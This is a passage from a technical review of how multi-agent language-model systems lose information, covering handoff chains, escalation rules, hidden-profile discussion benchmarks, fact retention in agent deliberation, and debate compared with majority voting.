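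A chain can also lose information without becoming less accurate. Suppose the first agent's verdict is right 99% of the time in the half of cases where its evidence is strong, and 81% of the time in the other half, where its evidence is weaker. Its average accuracy is still 90%. A reader who learns the verdict and the strength of the evidence has 0.391 bits of uncertainty left, compared with 0.469 for a reader who learns only the verdict. Both readers are right equally often, but only the first can tell which verdicts are less reliable.

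### When a check helps

A reviewer's verdict *V* is one more message. If the reviewer works from *H* alone, then *R*(*H*, *V*) = *R*(*H*), so the verdict does not help the ideal decision maker. Under logarithmic loss, the gain from any verdict is *I*(*Y*; *V* | *H*), which is positive only if *V* provides information about *Y* that *H* does not.

New evidence may still be too weak to change a decision. Suppose the original verdict, with its 90% accuracy, is supplemented by a separate test that is right 80% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. When the two disagree, the verdict still has a 69% chance of being right, so the decision maker should keep it, and accuracy stays at 90%. But the test reduces the remaining uncertainty from 0.469 to 0.364 bits, and the disagreements show which cases are worth checking again.

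In the November 2026 revision of their paper, Ao and colleagues tested the value of new evidence. A language model planner used short reports to assign service tasks to providers or recognise that no assignment was possible. Each report either named a particular provider or left open whether some other provider was available. The planner got five of eight cases right. A reviewer in a fresh session, working from the same reports, also got five right. Another fresh reviewer that could open the full records got all eight right, after reading an average of 2.25 records per case.

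The cases were simple enough for the researchers to calculate the best possible decision from each set of reports. The planner and the first reviewer had already made that decision every time, so better reasoning could not have improved their odds, even though the decision had an average 45% chance of being wrong. Eight cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and in real tasks people can rarely calculate the best possible decision. But the experiment separates bad reasoning by the reviewer from a lack of facts, two explanations for a failed review that are usually hard to tell apart.

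The revised paper also shows that the best message depends on whether the reader can return to the source. Suppose an agent inspects a set of resources and can report only ten yes-or-no answers. It can say which of ten named resources are available, or it can use the ten answers to give the location of a backup among 1,024 possible places. If requests for each named resource are more common than requests for the backup, the first report gives more correct answers straight away. But finding the backup with certainty can then take 1,023 checks of individual locations, while no request takes more than one check with the second report. An easy way to read the full record would remove most of this difference. Without one, developers who judge reports only by the accuracy of the next answer could choose reports that make later requests require many more checks.

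### When to escalate a case

Some cases should go to a person, or to an agent with more evidence or ability. Under the rule that Ao and colleagues derive, a system should escalate a case when the expected loss from its best automated decision exceeds the expected loss from review. If *m* is what the system has seen, *a* is a possible decision and ℓ is the loss function, the condition is

minₐ E[ℓ(*a*, *Y*) | *m*] > expected loss from review given *m*.

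The loss from review includes its price, the delay, and any mistakes the reviewer still makes. The rule is optimal because it picks the option with the lower expected loss in each case, given the information available at that point.

Suppose that a wrong decision about the code costs 100, while a review costs 8 and always finds the truth. A reader who knows only the original verdict faces an expected loss of 10 from accepting it, and so should escalate every case at a cost of 8 each. A reader who also knows the strength of the evidence faces an expected loss of 1 in the strong cases and 19 in the weak ones, and so should escalate only the weak cases, at an average cost of 4.5. Leaving out the strength of the evidence therefore raises the average cost from 4.5 to 8, even though it doesn't change any verdict.

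Handoffs also make review more valuable. With the reversals from the earlier example, the expected automated loss is 18 after one summary and 24.4 after two. If a review counts as a loss of 15, it is worthwhile for either summary but not for the original verdict.

The UT Austin formula for deciding whether to delegate a check, *p* × *L* > *C*, rests on the same comparison.

The hard part of applying the escalation rule in practice is estimating the probabilities. The rule would not have helped in the customer-database case, because the expected loss would have looked small once the tests had passed and the review was favourable.

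### The relay experiment

In the March version, Ao and colleagues also used 200 multiple-choice questions to test how much accuracy real models lose in a chain. A single agent answering the questions directly was right 90.7% of the time. In the chains, the first agent read the question and wrote a message, each later agent read only the previous agent's message, and the last one answered.

| Set-up | Correct answers |
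|---|---|
| One agent | 90.7% |
| Two stages | 41.2% |
| Three stages | 43.5% |
| Five stages | 22.5% |

Accuracy fell by more than half at the first handoff. The small rise from two to three stages is within sampling error for 200 questions. Even if the rise were real, it would not contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns what an ideal reader could do with each message, and an actual model may do better with a later message than with an earlier one.

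This test was extreme because the prompt told the first agent not to answer the question, and the later agents never saw the question. The agent that had to reach a conclusion had neither the evidence nor a conclusion from the one agent that had seen it. Most real handoffs at least state the question, and an orchestrator usually keeps the user's request in its own context. The 22.5% therefore shows how badly a chain can fail when its messages leave out both the question and the answer, but it is a poor estimate of the loss from ordinary delegation.

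On a subset of 50 questions, the researchers compared prose messages with messages that gave a probability for each answer. The relay was right 75.2% of the time with probabilities and 58.1% with prose. This fits the theory, since correct probabilities contain everything an ideal decision maker needs to choose an answer. However, the first agent had to work out which answer was likely in order to give probabilities, while the instructions for the prose relay forbade it to answer. Some of the 17-point gap probably comes from this difference in instructions rather than from the message format.

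### Chains that lose less

A capable model loses very little when it only has to copy facts. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) passed short briefs along a chain of agents, each of which rewrote the previous agent's version. Each brief contained twelve facts, such as names, quantities and deadlines. After six rewrites by a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts were still recoverable in all five formats tested, which ranged from free prose to JSON, a structured data format. All of the facts were recoverable when the agents wrote in prose and were told to convey every fact and keep names and numbers verbatim. A much weaker model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, preserved between 61% and 82%, depending on the format.

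Zeng cites the fall from 90.7% to 22.5% and argues that such collapses happen because the stages of the chain have to transform the content. That explanation seems right for the relay of Ao and colleagues, where the first agent had to turn a question into something that was neither the question nor its answer.

Zeng also put a wrong name into some of the briefs after the weak model's third rewrite. It remained after the sixth in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. Nothing else in the brief implied the right name, so even an ideal reader could not have corrected it. Structured messages can keep an error from spreading to neighbouring facts but cannot restore evidence the chain has lost.

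Something an agent has to work out is harder to pass on. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) had six models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, play 56 small text games with hidden rules. A single agent played eight rounds of a game and kept its whole history. In the relay version, eight agents each played one round and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. After eight rounds, the relay did about as well as the single agent had after four. The notes lost between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history.

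The length limit was not the main problem. The designer of each game could state all its rules in 300 characters, and a model with the designer's note reached the goal in 95.8% of rounds, compared with 0.6% without it. Liu then varied what the agents could see:

- When each new agent received the full record of earlier rounds, it did as well as the single agent. Changing the agent cost nothing.
- When each new agent still received only a 300-character note, but the writer of the note could read the full record, the relay recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where the loss was greatest.

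So most of the loss came from summarising summaries. In the chain formula, a note written from the full record is one handoff from the evidence, while the eighth note in an ordinary relay carries the losses of all the earlier notes. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes contained 47% of a game's rules when it could read the full record and 24% when it could not.

The coin-flip example helps explain this. If a rule is visible only across several rounds, the observations from any one round may look worthless to the agent deciding what to keep. Liu found that asking agents for evidence, or for a structured list of confirmed and rejected ideas, made little difference. Longer notes helped because they preserved more of the raw observations. The practical advice is to rewrite a summary of unfinished work from the original record each time, which requires the harness to keep that record.

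The chain formula also assumes that later agents see only the previous message. When they have evidence of their own, they can correct some errors, though much less than an ideal decision maker would. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), an agent received a view that differed from its own evidence-based judgement in 366 of 576 handoffs. It changed the view 42% of the time and returned to its own judgement 22% of the time. On average, it moved only 24% of the way back to its own judgement. An ideal decision maker with the same evidence would give the earlier view weight only for any new evidence it contained.

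### Models that do not use all their evidence

The proof of the ceiling assumes a decision maker that can simulate the whole network. A single call to a real model may not be able to do that, so a second reading or a second agent can improve the result without new evidence.

Repeating a prompt is about the simplest example. The second copy adds no information, so an ideal reader would gain nothing from it. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested seven models in early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that a second copy still helped when the models answered without reasoning first. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 tests and fell significantly in none. When asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was right 21.33% of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97.33% with two.

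These models process text from left to right, so they can take account of a question that follows the list only when they read the list again in the second copy. Adding full stops to make the prompt equally long did not help, which suggests that the second reading itself made the difference. When the models were asked to think step by step, repetition helped in five of 28 tests, hurt in one and made no significant difference in the rest. Models often restate the question as they reason, so a second copy gives them little.

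Dividing a long text can have a similar effect. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a model write programs that search a long prompt and call the model again on selected pieces. With GPT-5, across four kinds of long-context task, the method beat compaction by a median of 26% and Claude Code by 13%, at a comparable cost. The calls had no evidence beyond the original prompt, but each processed less text at once.

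Information theory usually measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could learn. By that measure, a message listing the prime factors of a large number adds nothing to the number itself, but it is very informative to anyone who cannot factor the number. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure that accounts for the observer's limits. In the notation used here, we could replace *R*(*X*) with *R*ᵥ(*X*), the lowest expected loss achievable with a set *V* of procedures that a given model can carry out. The data processing inequality then no longer holds, and a message written from *H* can be more useful to the model than *H* itself.

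Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make the same point with AlphaZero, a program that used the rules of board games and its own games to learn to play better than humans. By the usual measures it gained almost no information, because both the rules and the learning procedure have short descriptions. They argue that any useful measure of information has to depend on how much computation the observer can do.

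Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with a sequence of agents that passed messages, as the evidence became harder to use. They gave Qwen3-30B questions that required several steps of reasoning, and allowed both setups the same total amount of reasoning text. When they replaced 30% of the words or word fragments in the input at random, the single agent did better. When they replaced 70%, the sequence of agents did clearly better. In tests that added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead throughout.

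An ideal reader would have gained nothing from the sequence at any level of corruption, so the reversal shows a limit in how the single agent used its context. It also shows that such limits do not always give teams an advantage. Only experiments can show whether a second session without new evidence, such as a fresh reviewer rereading finished work, is worth running, because the answer depends on the model and the task.

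### Comparing designs fairly

Because evidence and computation can both improve a result, a comparison between one agent and several has to control for both. Ao and colleagues call for comparisons that match the information available to each design. Otherwise, a team may score higher because it can open files that the single agent cannot, or lower because its last agent never sees the question. In the relay experiment, the last agent doesn't see the question, so the result combines the effects of withholding the question and passing messages.

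The review experiment with service assignments has the first problem, because the successful reviewer was a second agent and could also read the full records, which the planner could not. In a separate experiment in the same paper, a single coordinator that could open the records from the start handled 24 assignments of the same general kind and got every one right. Access to the records therefore seems to explain the improvement, and there is no sign that a separate reviewer was necessary.

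In *Lost in Delegation*, the team could search twice as much as the single agent but still did worse on recent facts. An ideal team with that much search access would have done at least as well, so the shortfall must come from how the agents searched and what they passed on.

With real models, giving a single agent the same information as a team is not enough for a fair comparison, as prompt repetition shows. Several agents usually make more model calls than one, and extra calls can raise accuracy even when the agents never communicate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes recording six resources for each design: reasoning text, total text, money, time, separate attempts, and outside tool calls. To show that a team adds something, researchers should compare it with a single-agent method that uses at least as much as the team of whichever resources they chose to match. They can show that the team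 adds nothing by using a single-agent method that uses no more of those resources than the team does.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reviewed nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer from one model and the study also reported a repeated-answer baseline, such as a majority vote. In 53 of the 123, the team did no better than the repeated answers. Such a vote adds no new evidence or communication, so comparing a team with it is a useful test of whether the agents' messages contributed anything.

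*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compares a team of a planner, an executor and a critic with a single agent. With the same total number of model calls, the team did not beat the single agent. When the team could use two to three times as much computation, the team and the single agent both scored 0.739.

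## Do agents that discuss a question keep its facts and their disagreement?

Unlike a one-way handoff, a discussion lets agents read one another's messages and reply over several rounds, so a fact missing from one message can still come up in the next. When the agents start with different evidence, groups of language models usually decide far less well than one reader who has all of it, though an ideal group could match that reader by sharing everything. The groups tend to discuss what every agent already knows, and they lose details and minority positions over the rounds.

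### The hidden profile task

In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced a test of this problem, the hidden profile task. The facts that all group members share favour a wrong option. Each member also has private facts, and the group can identify the right option only by pooling them.

Suppose three agents have to choose between two suppliers, Alder and Birch, and every fact in a supplier's favour counts equally. All three agents know the same four facts, and each also knows one fact that the others don't. This example simplifies a task from *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which a hiring panel counts findings about two candidates.

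| | Facts for Alder | Facts for Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all three agents | 3 | 1 |
| Private to each agent | 0 | 1 |
| What one agent sees | 3 | 2 |
| All facts together | 3 | 4 |

Every agent sees Alder ahead by three to two, so if the agents vote before the discussion, they all wrongly choose Alder. An agent that hears one of the other two private facts sees a tie, and only an agent that hears both sees Birch ahead.

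Even when agents choose facts at random, private facts are less likely to come up than shared ones. If each agent mentions two of its five facts, the probability that someone mentions a given shared fact is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, because three agents could bring it up. The probability is 40% for a given private fact, which only one agent has, and 0.4³, or 6.4%, for all three private facts. An agent that picks facts to support its current preference is even less likely to mention its private fact, because that fact supports the other supplier.

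Agents that exchange only their opinions can lose the facts that would settle a question. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered and another knows which type arrived. Whichever type each agent has seen, it correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, so the agents learn nothing by exchanging these probabilities but can settle the question by exchanging the types. In a test with several such properties, a formula that combined the agents' probabilities got 44 of 60 cases right, while a model that received the underlying specifications got all 60 right.

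### Groups of models compared with one informed agent

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026; first posted in May 2025) turned the hidden profile task into a benchmark called HiddenBench. In one of its 65 tasks, four village leaders have to choose where to evacuate. They all know that West City has well-stocked hotels across a bridge, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each leader also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the right choice is to take the driveway to North Hill.

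Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from studies of people and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents got it right at least 80% of the time when they had every fact and at most 20% of the time when they had only their own facts. The agents vote, discuss the question and vote again. For comparison, other agents receive every fact at the start and vote without discussion.

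Across 15 models, 30.1% of votes were right after discussion, compared with 80.7% for agents that had every fact. The table includes some of these results and a later test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*.

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | With every fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, the same three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
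| Gemini 2.5 Pro, all tasks | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all tasks | 15.8% | 47.4% | 93.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 15. GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower after discussion than it did when given every fact. Models that solved the tasks well alone did not reliably solve them well in a group.

### Why private facts stay private

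Li and colleagues argue that agents fail to consider what others might know but have not mentioned. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs. The weaker groups agree on an option that looks good on the shared facts before anyone asks for more information. In the better groups, agents say when a fact is new to them and ask what else is missing.

The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from a test on 18 tasks in which every agent's first message automatically included all its facts. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the models could use the facts once they had them. The starting scores are oddly low (Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% on the full benchmark), which makes the size of the gain uncertain. Adding an agent that summarised the discussion after each round helped less, raising GPT-4.1 to 24.1% and Gemini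 2.5 Flash to 71.3%.

Prompting agents to share information helped only partly. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups reached 36.7% accuracy with a prompt mentioning that agents had different information, and 46.7% with an instruction to share everything. Longer discussions did not solve the problem either. Accuracy rose from 10.8% with five rounds to 23.3% with 15, then fell to 13.3% with 20.

The benchmark's instructions probably contribute to the failure by telling agents to keep each message to "one or two sentences". In the evacuation task, each agent has eight facts and no way to identify the private one, so it has to leave most of them out of any one message. Agents with room to list all their facts might do much better.

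Agents also share facts selectively. Mansuri and colleagues found that models that reason before answering mostly shared evidence for their own choice. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model that does not reason first, shared the decisive evidence more often but used it less well.

In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) searched HiddenBench discussions between DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash agents for the agents' private facts. Only 1.7% of the facts appeared in full in any message, though this count misses paraphrases. Reading the discussions also did not improve the model's accuracy. A separate call to the model chose correctly 25.6% of the time after reading the whole transcript, 35.9% with no notes, and 89.7% with every fact.

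### Getting the facts into the discussion

A little structure in the discussion helps a great deal. Li and colleagues had each agent spend two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving one reason the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, the agents summarised the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty. On the same 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 reached 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.7%, although nobody told the agents that they held different facts.

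Babu and colleagues used a controller to choose the next step in a discussion. It can ask for new evidence, challenge the leading answer, ask an agent to explain a disagreement, or call on an agent that has spoken little. The best version raised average accuracy across 12 models from 26% to 83%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved every task. Performance fell most when the controller no longer called on quiet agents. The method takes a lot of computation because it can generate several candidate messages before choosing one.

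A group should not always favour what only one agent knows. In HiddenBench, the private facts are useful and the shared ones misleading, but in ordinary work a private fact may be the misleading one. Imel and colleagues wrote tasks that varied which facts were misleading, and tested short records of a discussion that prioritised the facts that the fewest agents had stated. Two small models that read these records were right 90% to 97% of the time when the private facts supported the right option and the shared ones a wrong option, but only 18% to 40% of the time when the roles were reversed.

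A record can also mislead by listing who stated each fact. In cases where the shared facts were misleading, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose correctly 72.8% of the time when given every fact with these labels, and 97.2% of the time without the labels. The model seems to have treated a fact stated by four agents as better supported, although all four had received it from the researchers.

### Following facts through a contested discussion

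Hidden profile tasks have a right answer. In June 2026, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, examined questions on which people disagree. They used 710 personal dilemmas from an internet forum, where the question was whether the author was in the wrong, and 1,044 news articles, for which GPT-5 wrote a yes-or-no question. They chose dilemmas that had divided human judges. Each discussion followed the same steps:

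1. GPT-5 split the background into atomic facts, which are short statements that can be understood and checked on their own. After it had merged overlapping facts, an average of 11.8 remained for a dilemma and 15.8 for a news article.
2. GPT-5 marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone interpreted or judged the issue. This applied to about eight facts per issue.
3. GPT-5 arranged the facts into four partial views, which could overlap. No view had all the facts, but together they covered every one.
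4. Each agent received one view and an assigned answer, yes or no. It wrote an opening post that was supposed to mention all its facts.
5. In each of three further rounds, the agent read its own previous message and those of its neighbours, then wrote one paragraph with its updated view. The prompt asked it to keep its known facts as far as possible.

The researchers compared three communication patterns. In the fully connected pattern, every agent reads messages from every other agent. In a binary tree, an agent reads messages from the one above it and up to two below it. In a chain, an agent reads messages from the agents on either side, so messages travel both ways, unlike in the relays discussed earlier.

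After each round, GPT-5 compared every message with the full list of facts. The researchers measured retention with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of facts two sets have in common by the number in either set:

*J*(*X*, *Y*) = |*X* ∩ *Y*| / |*X* ∪ *Y*|.

For the group, *X* contains all the facts the agents started with, and *Y* contains all the facts in their current messages. The result is the share of the starting facts that still appear in at least one message.

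Another score compares each agent's original facts with those in its latest message, but it falls when an agent adds facts as well as when it loses them. An agent that keeps its four critical facts and adds four from other agents scores 4/8, or 0.5, the same as one that drops two and adds none. In fully connected GPT-4.1 discussions of the dilemmas, this score fell from 0.96 to 0.35 in the first round, while 79% of the critical facts still appeared somewhere in the group. The group figures are therefore a better measure of loss.

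Stance entropy measures disagreement. It uses the same formula as the remaining uncertainty in the earlier code example, except that *p* is the share of agents that answer yes. An even split gives 1 bit, a three-to-one split 0.81 bits and unanimity 0.

### How many facts survived

Almost every critical fact appeared in the opening posts. The table shows the share that still appeared in at least one message after three rounds.

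| Model and issues | Fully connected | Tree | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, dilemmas | 47% | 35% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1, news | 32% | 28% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, dilemmas | 77% | 77% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, news | 65% | 62% | 63% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, dilemmas | 78% | 77% | 78% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, news | 72% | 70% | 71% |

The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to 72% of critical facts, is for GPT-4.1 on news. Qwen 3.5 Flash lost about 22% on the dilemmas. The choice of model affected the loss much more than the communication pattern did. Part of the difference between models may come from how briefly they write. When Wan and colleagues asked for brief descriptions of 100 news articles, GPT-4.1 wrote 87 words on average, Qwen 133 and Gemini 146.

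Rewriting alone explains only some of the loss. When GPT-4.1 agents revised their own messages about news for three rounds without reading other agents' messages, the share of critical facts they kept fell by 19.2 percentage points, compared with 67.8 points in full discussion. Much of the difference could be because each agent writes only one paragraph, and answering other agents' arguments leaves less room for facts.

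The agents also came to agree. In the GPT-4.1 groups, stance entropy fell steadily over the three rounds on both kinds of issue and in all three patterns.

### Changing the agents

Wan and colleagues tried to slow the loss of facts and disagreement by giving agents different personas. Agents told to stick stubbornly to their views kept far more of their disagreement but hardly any more facts, so a group can evidently stay divided while its members lose the reasons for their positions.

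On news, groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of critical facts, while groups that mixed three GPT models kept 35.7%. Wan and colleagues conclude that diversity slows the loss of facts. But fully connected groups that used only one of the three model families kept about 56% on average, and the Gemini-only and Qwen-only groups kept more than the group that mixed families. The benefit of mixing families seems to come mainly from including models that write in more detail.

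### What a missing fact proves

Agents see only the latest messages, not their original list of facts, so once a fact disappears from every message, they can't use it in later rounds. But the fact may already have influenced their answers. An agent that changes its answer because of a news detail in round one doesn't need to repeat the detail in round three. A harness that kept the earlier messages could also recover a lost fact.

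Not every fact needs to reach the other agents. In one of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent held a table of 16 or 64 entries and another needed the contents of a single entry. When the second agent asked for it first, the table holder could send only that entry, and the pair was right in all 100 cases. When the table holder instead sent as much of the table as would fit in a message of the same short length, the pair gave 74 right answers. In a larger test, Qwen3.5-27B received the whole table and still got three of 25 cases wrong, until it had more room to reason. Counting the facts in messages doesn't show whether an omission was harmful or whether the recipient used what it received.

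Wan and colleagues used GPT-5 to rate whether the facts remaining after discussion would seriously mislead a reader. They were rated misleading for 31% of dilemmas after one round and 64.5% after three, and for 34% and 58% of news issues. Losing more facts went with more misleading results, but the correlations were modest, at about −0.26 and −0.31. Someone who reads only the final messages might therefore get a distorted picture, though this rests on a model's ratings.

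They also tested discussion on dilemmas where people nearly all agreed and a single model with the full story gave the right verdict. After discussion, the majority verdict was wrong in 19.2% of them. This figure doesn't measure how much harm the loss of facts does. The single model got all of these dilemmas right, so discussion could only match it or do worse. The agents also started with partial information and an assigned stance, so some groups might have reached the wrong verdict even if no facts had been lost.

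The assigned stances also make the loss of disagreement hard to interpret. An agent told to argue "no" might have answered "yes" on its own, and its move to "yes" would then remove a disagreement that the researchers had created. Wan and colleagues found that the final majority matched the model's direct answer in 59% to 76% of cases, and they interpret this as groups falling back on the model's prior leanings. But the model had the full background when it gave its direct answer, so a match could equally mean that the group had reached the conclusion the evidence supports.

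The measurements also contain some error. GPT-5 labelled which facts each message contained and was told not to count partial facts, so it could record a shortened fact as lost. To check the labels, human annotators picked the critical fact from a pair. They matched GPT-5 76.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and their agreement with one another was moderate, at 0.541. Mislabelling is unlikely to explain the overall decline, though, because retention of all facts fell even further than retention of critical ones. The study gives good evidence that discussion removes detail from what agents write, but much weaker evidence about how often this makes their decisions worse.

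### When agreement is the aim

Agreement on a contested issue can be a fault, even if the agents reach it politely and for plausible reasons. Human judges had disagreed about the forum dilemmas, so a unanimous "yes" would falsely suggest to a user that the matter was settled. The user would learn more from an account of the main positions and the facts behind each. Keeping the agents stubborn would not produce that account, because the stubborn groups also lost their facts.

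Agents should converge on a question with one answer, but only after they have shared the evidence. The evacuation group fails if it agrees on West City before anyone mentions the dam, but if its members never agree, the village is left without a decision. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents to be very conflictual, 25.8% of individual votes were right, but no group produced a correct majority. One adversarial agent among four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%, so deliberately added dissent can disrupt a group that was already sharing its facts.

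People also agree too early, but models do so more readily. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) compared 500 human group chats about a logic puzzle with discussions between small open models such as Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b. The model groups followed majorities more often, brought up fewer ideas that only one member had, and settled earlier. Following a majority helped when its answer was better than the model's own and hurt when it was worse. When only one of three models started with the right answer, the group's average final score was below that model's initial score in about half the runs. Human groups did no better by this measure.

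Public agreement can also hide disagreement. Mansuri and colleagues asked agents for a public answer and, in a separate call, a private one. In their mathematical model, an agent that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway with probability *c*. If it does so, it also adopts that answer privately with probability *a*. Visible dissent moves agents towards the right answer at a net rate γ. A small minority that is right can then grow only if

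*c* < γ / (γ + *a*).

With γ = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, the limit is about 0.55, so the minority shrinks if dissenters give way more often than that. Telling agents that a lone correct dissent was worth more than agreement made them give way less often. But even with this instruction, models that reason before answering still gave way more often than their limit. They tended to adopt the majority's answer in private too, so they often had no disagreement left to voice.

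Many tasks involve both questions of fact and questions of judgment. Agents working on the customer database should be able to agree on which records the function deletes, because they can run it and check. The developer decides whether the company should delete duplicates or merge them and accept a more complicated program, and needs the case for each option more than the agents' vote.

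## Does debate between agents correct errors or spread them?

Agents in a multi-agent debate usually start with the same question and evidence, unlike agents in a hidden profile task, who start with different facts. Discussion can therefore help debating agents only if it leads them to use that shared evidence better. Debate corrects many wrong answers, but it also leads agents to abandon right ones. In most tests on models from 2024 and 2025, a simple vote on the agents' first answers did about as well as debate or better, and used less computation.

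### The standard procedure

A debate normally has four steps:

1. Each agent answers the question separately and gives its reasons.
2. The harness sends each agent the other agents' answers and reasons.
3. Each agent compares them with its own previous response and writes an updated answer. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, often two.
4. The harness takes the most common final answer.

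Du, Li and colleagues introduced this procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). They and others reported gains on arithmetic and other reasoning tasks, and many variants followed, some with assigned roles or with a judge in place of the vote. But Zhang, Cui and colleagues point out in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2025, later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*) that researchers often compared a new method only with one direct answer from one model. This comparison can't separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of generating more answers.

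### Voting without discussion

To separate the two, *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared a vote on five agents' first answers with a vote after a debate in which every agent read all the others' responses. The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks, which included arithmetic, medicine and common sense.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
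| Vote on five first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting's lead for Qwen comes from two mathematics benchmarks. On arithmetic, the vote on first answers was right 99% of the time, compared with 67% after five rounds of debate. On the other five benchmarks, voting and two rounds of debate were within three points of each other, with debate usually slightly ahead. Llama's results favoured voting more broadly. When a central agent combined the responses after each round, both models scored lower on average than a single agent. Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model tested on two benchmarks, did about equally well with voting and with the best debates.

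Zhang and colleagues tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. With GPT-4o-mini, debate beat a single direct answer in 34 of 45 comparisons, which fits the early reports. They also compared debate with chain of thought, in which one model reasons step by step before answering. No debate method did significantly better than chain of thought in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Self-consistency, which samples several chain-of-thought answers and takes the most common one, usually did better still.

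This comparison put two of the five debate methods, including the original one, at a disadvantage because they did not ask agents to reason step by step. Adding that instruction improved both. The other three methods already included it and still did poorly. With GPT-4o-mini, the original method beat chain of thought on both mathematics benchmarks and matched it on a third, according to Zhang and colleagues' own figures, although their text says it fell short on all nine benchmarks.

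### Why discussion may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model of debate. We can picture each agent's belief as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. To answer, the agent draws a ball at random and puts it back. After reading the group's answers, including its own, it adds one ball for each answer, in that answer's colour.

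Suppose three agents each have an urn of ten balls, six of them for the right answer. Each agent has a 60% chance of answering correctly, so the three answers add an average of 1.8 balls for the right answer to each urn. The expected share of balls for the right answer is now (6 + 1.8) / (10 + 3), which is still 60%.

In general, let *p* be the share of right balls in an agent's urn, *S* the number of balls and *n* the number of answers the agent reads. If the authors of those answers also have an average share of *p*, then

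expected new share = (*Sp* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*.

A martingale is a process whose expected next value always equals its current value. A single debate may move an agent towards the right answer or away from it, but these movements average to zero.

When the agents differ in ability, debate narrows the gap between them. If one agent starts at 90% and another at 50%, with ten balls each, a round of debate takes them to about 87% and 53% on average, which leaves the mean of the two at 70%. Choi and colleagues show that a measure of the whole group's belief remains a martingale in such mixed groups.

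Debate can still make the final vote worse by making the answers more alike. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If discussion brings them all to the same answer without changing how often each is right, the majority is correct only 60% of the time. Qwen's arithmetic results seem to need a further explanation, because the group scored 14 points below a single agent.

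The model's main assumption is that agents respond only to the number of votes for each answer, so a sound proof counts the same as a careless guess. Under that assumption, discussion cannot help on average. The usual case for debate, however, is that good arguments should persuade more often than bad ones. Choi and colleagues support the model by observing that the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat over the rounds, but this shows only how those language models behaved in that set-up.

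Other researchers have worked out what happens when the assumption fails. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that belief in the right answer rises on average if agents state their confidence, tend to be more confident when they are right, and give more weight to other agents' confident answers. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reaches a similar result for models trained to criticise the answers they read, if their criticism favours the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. The dispute is therefore about whether real agents can tell good arguments from bad ones.

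### Corrections and corruptions

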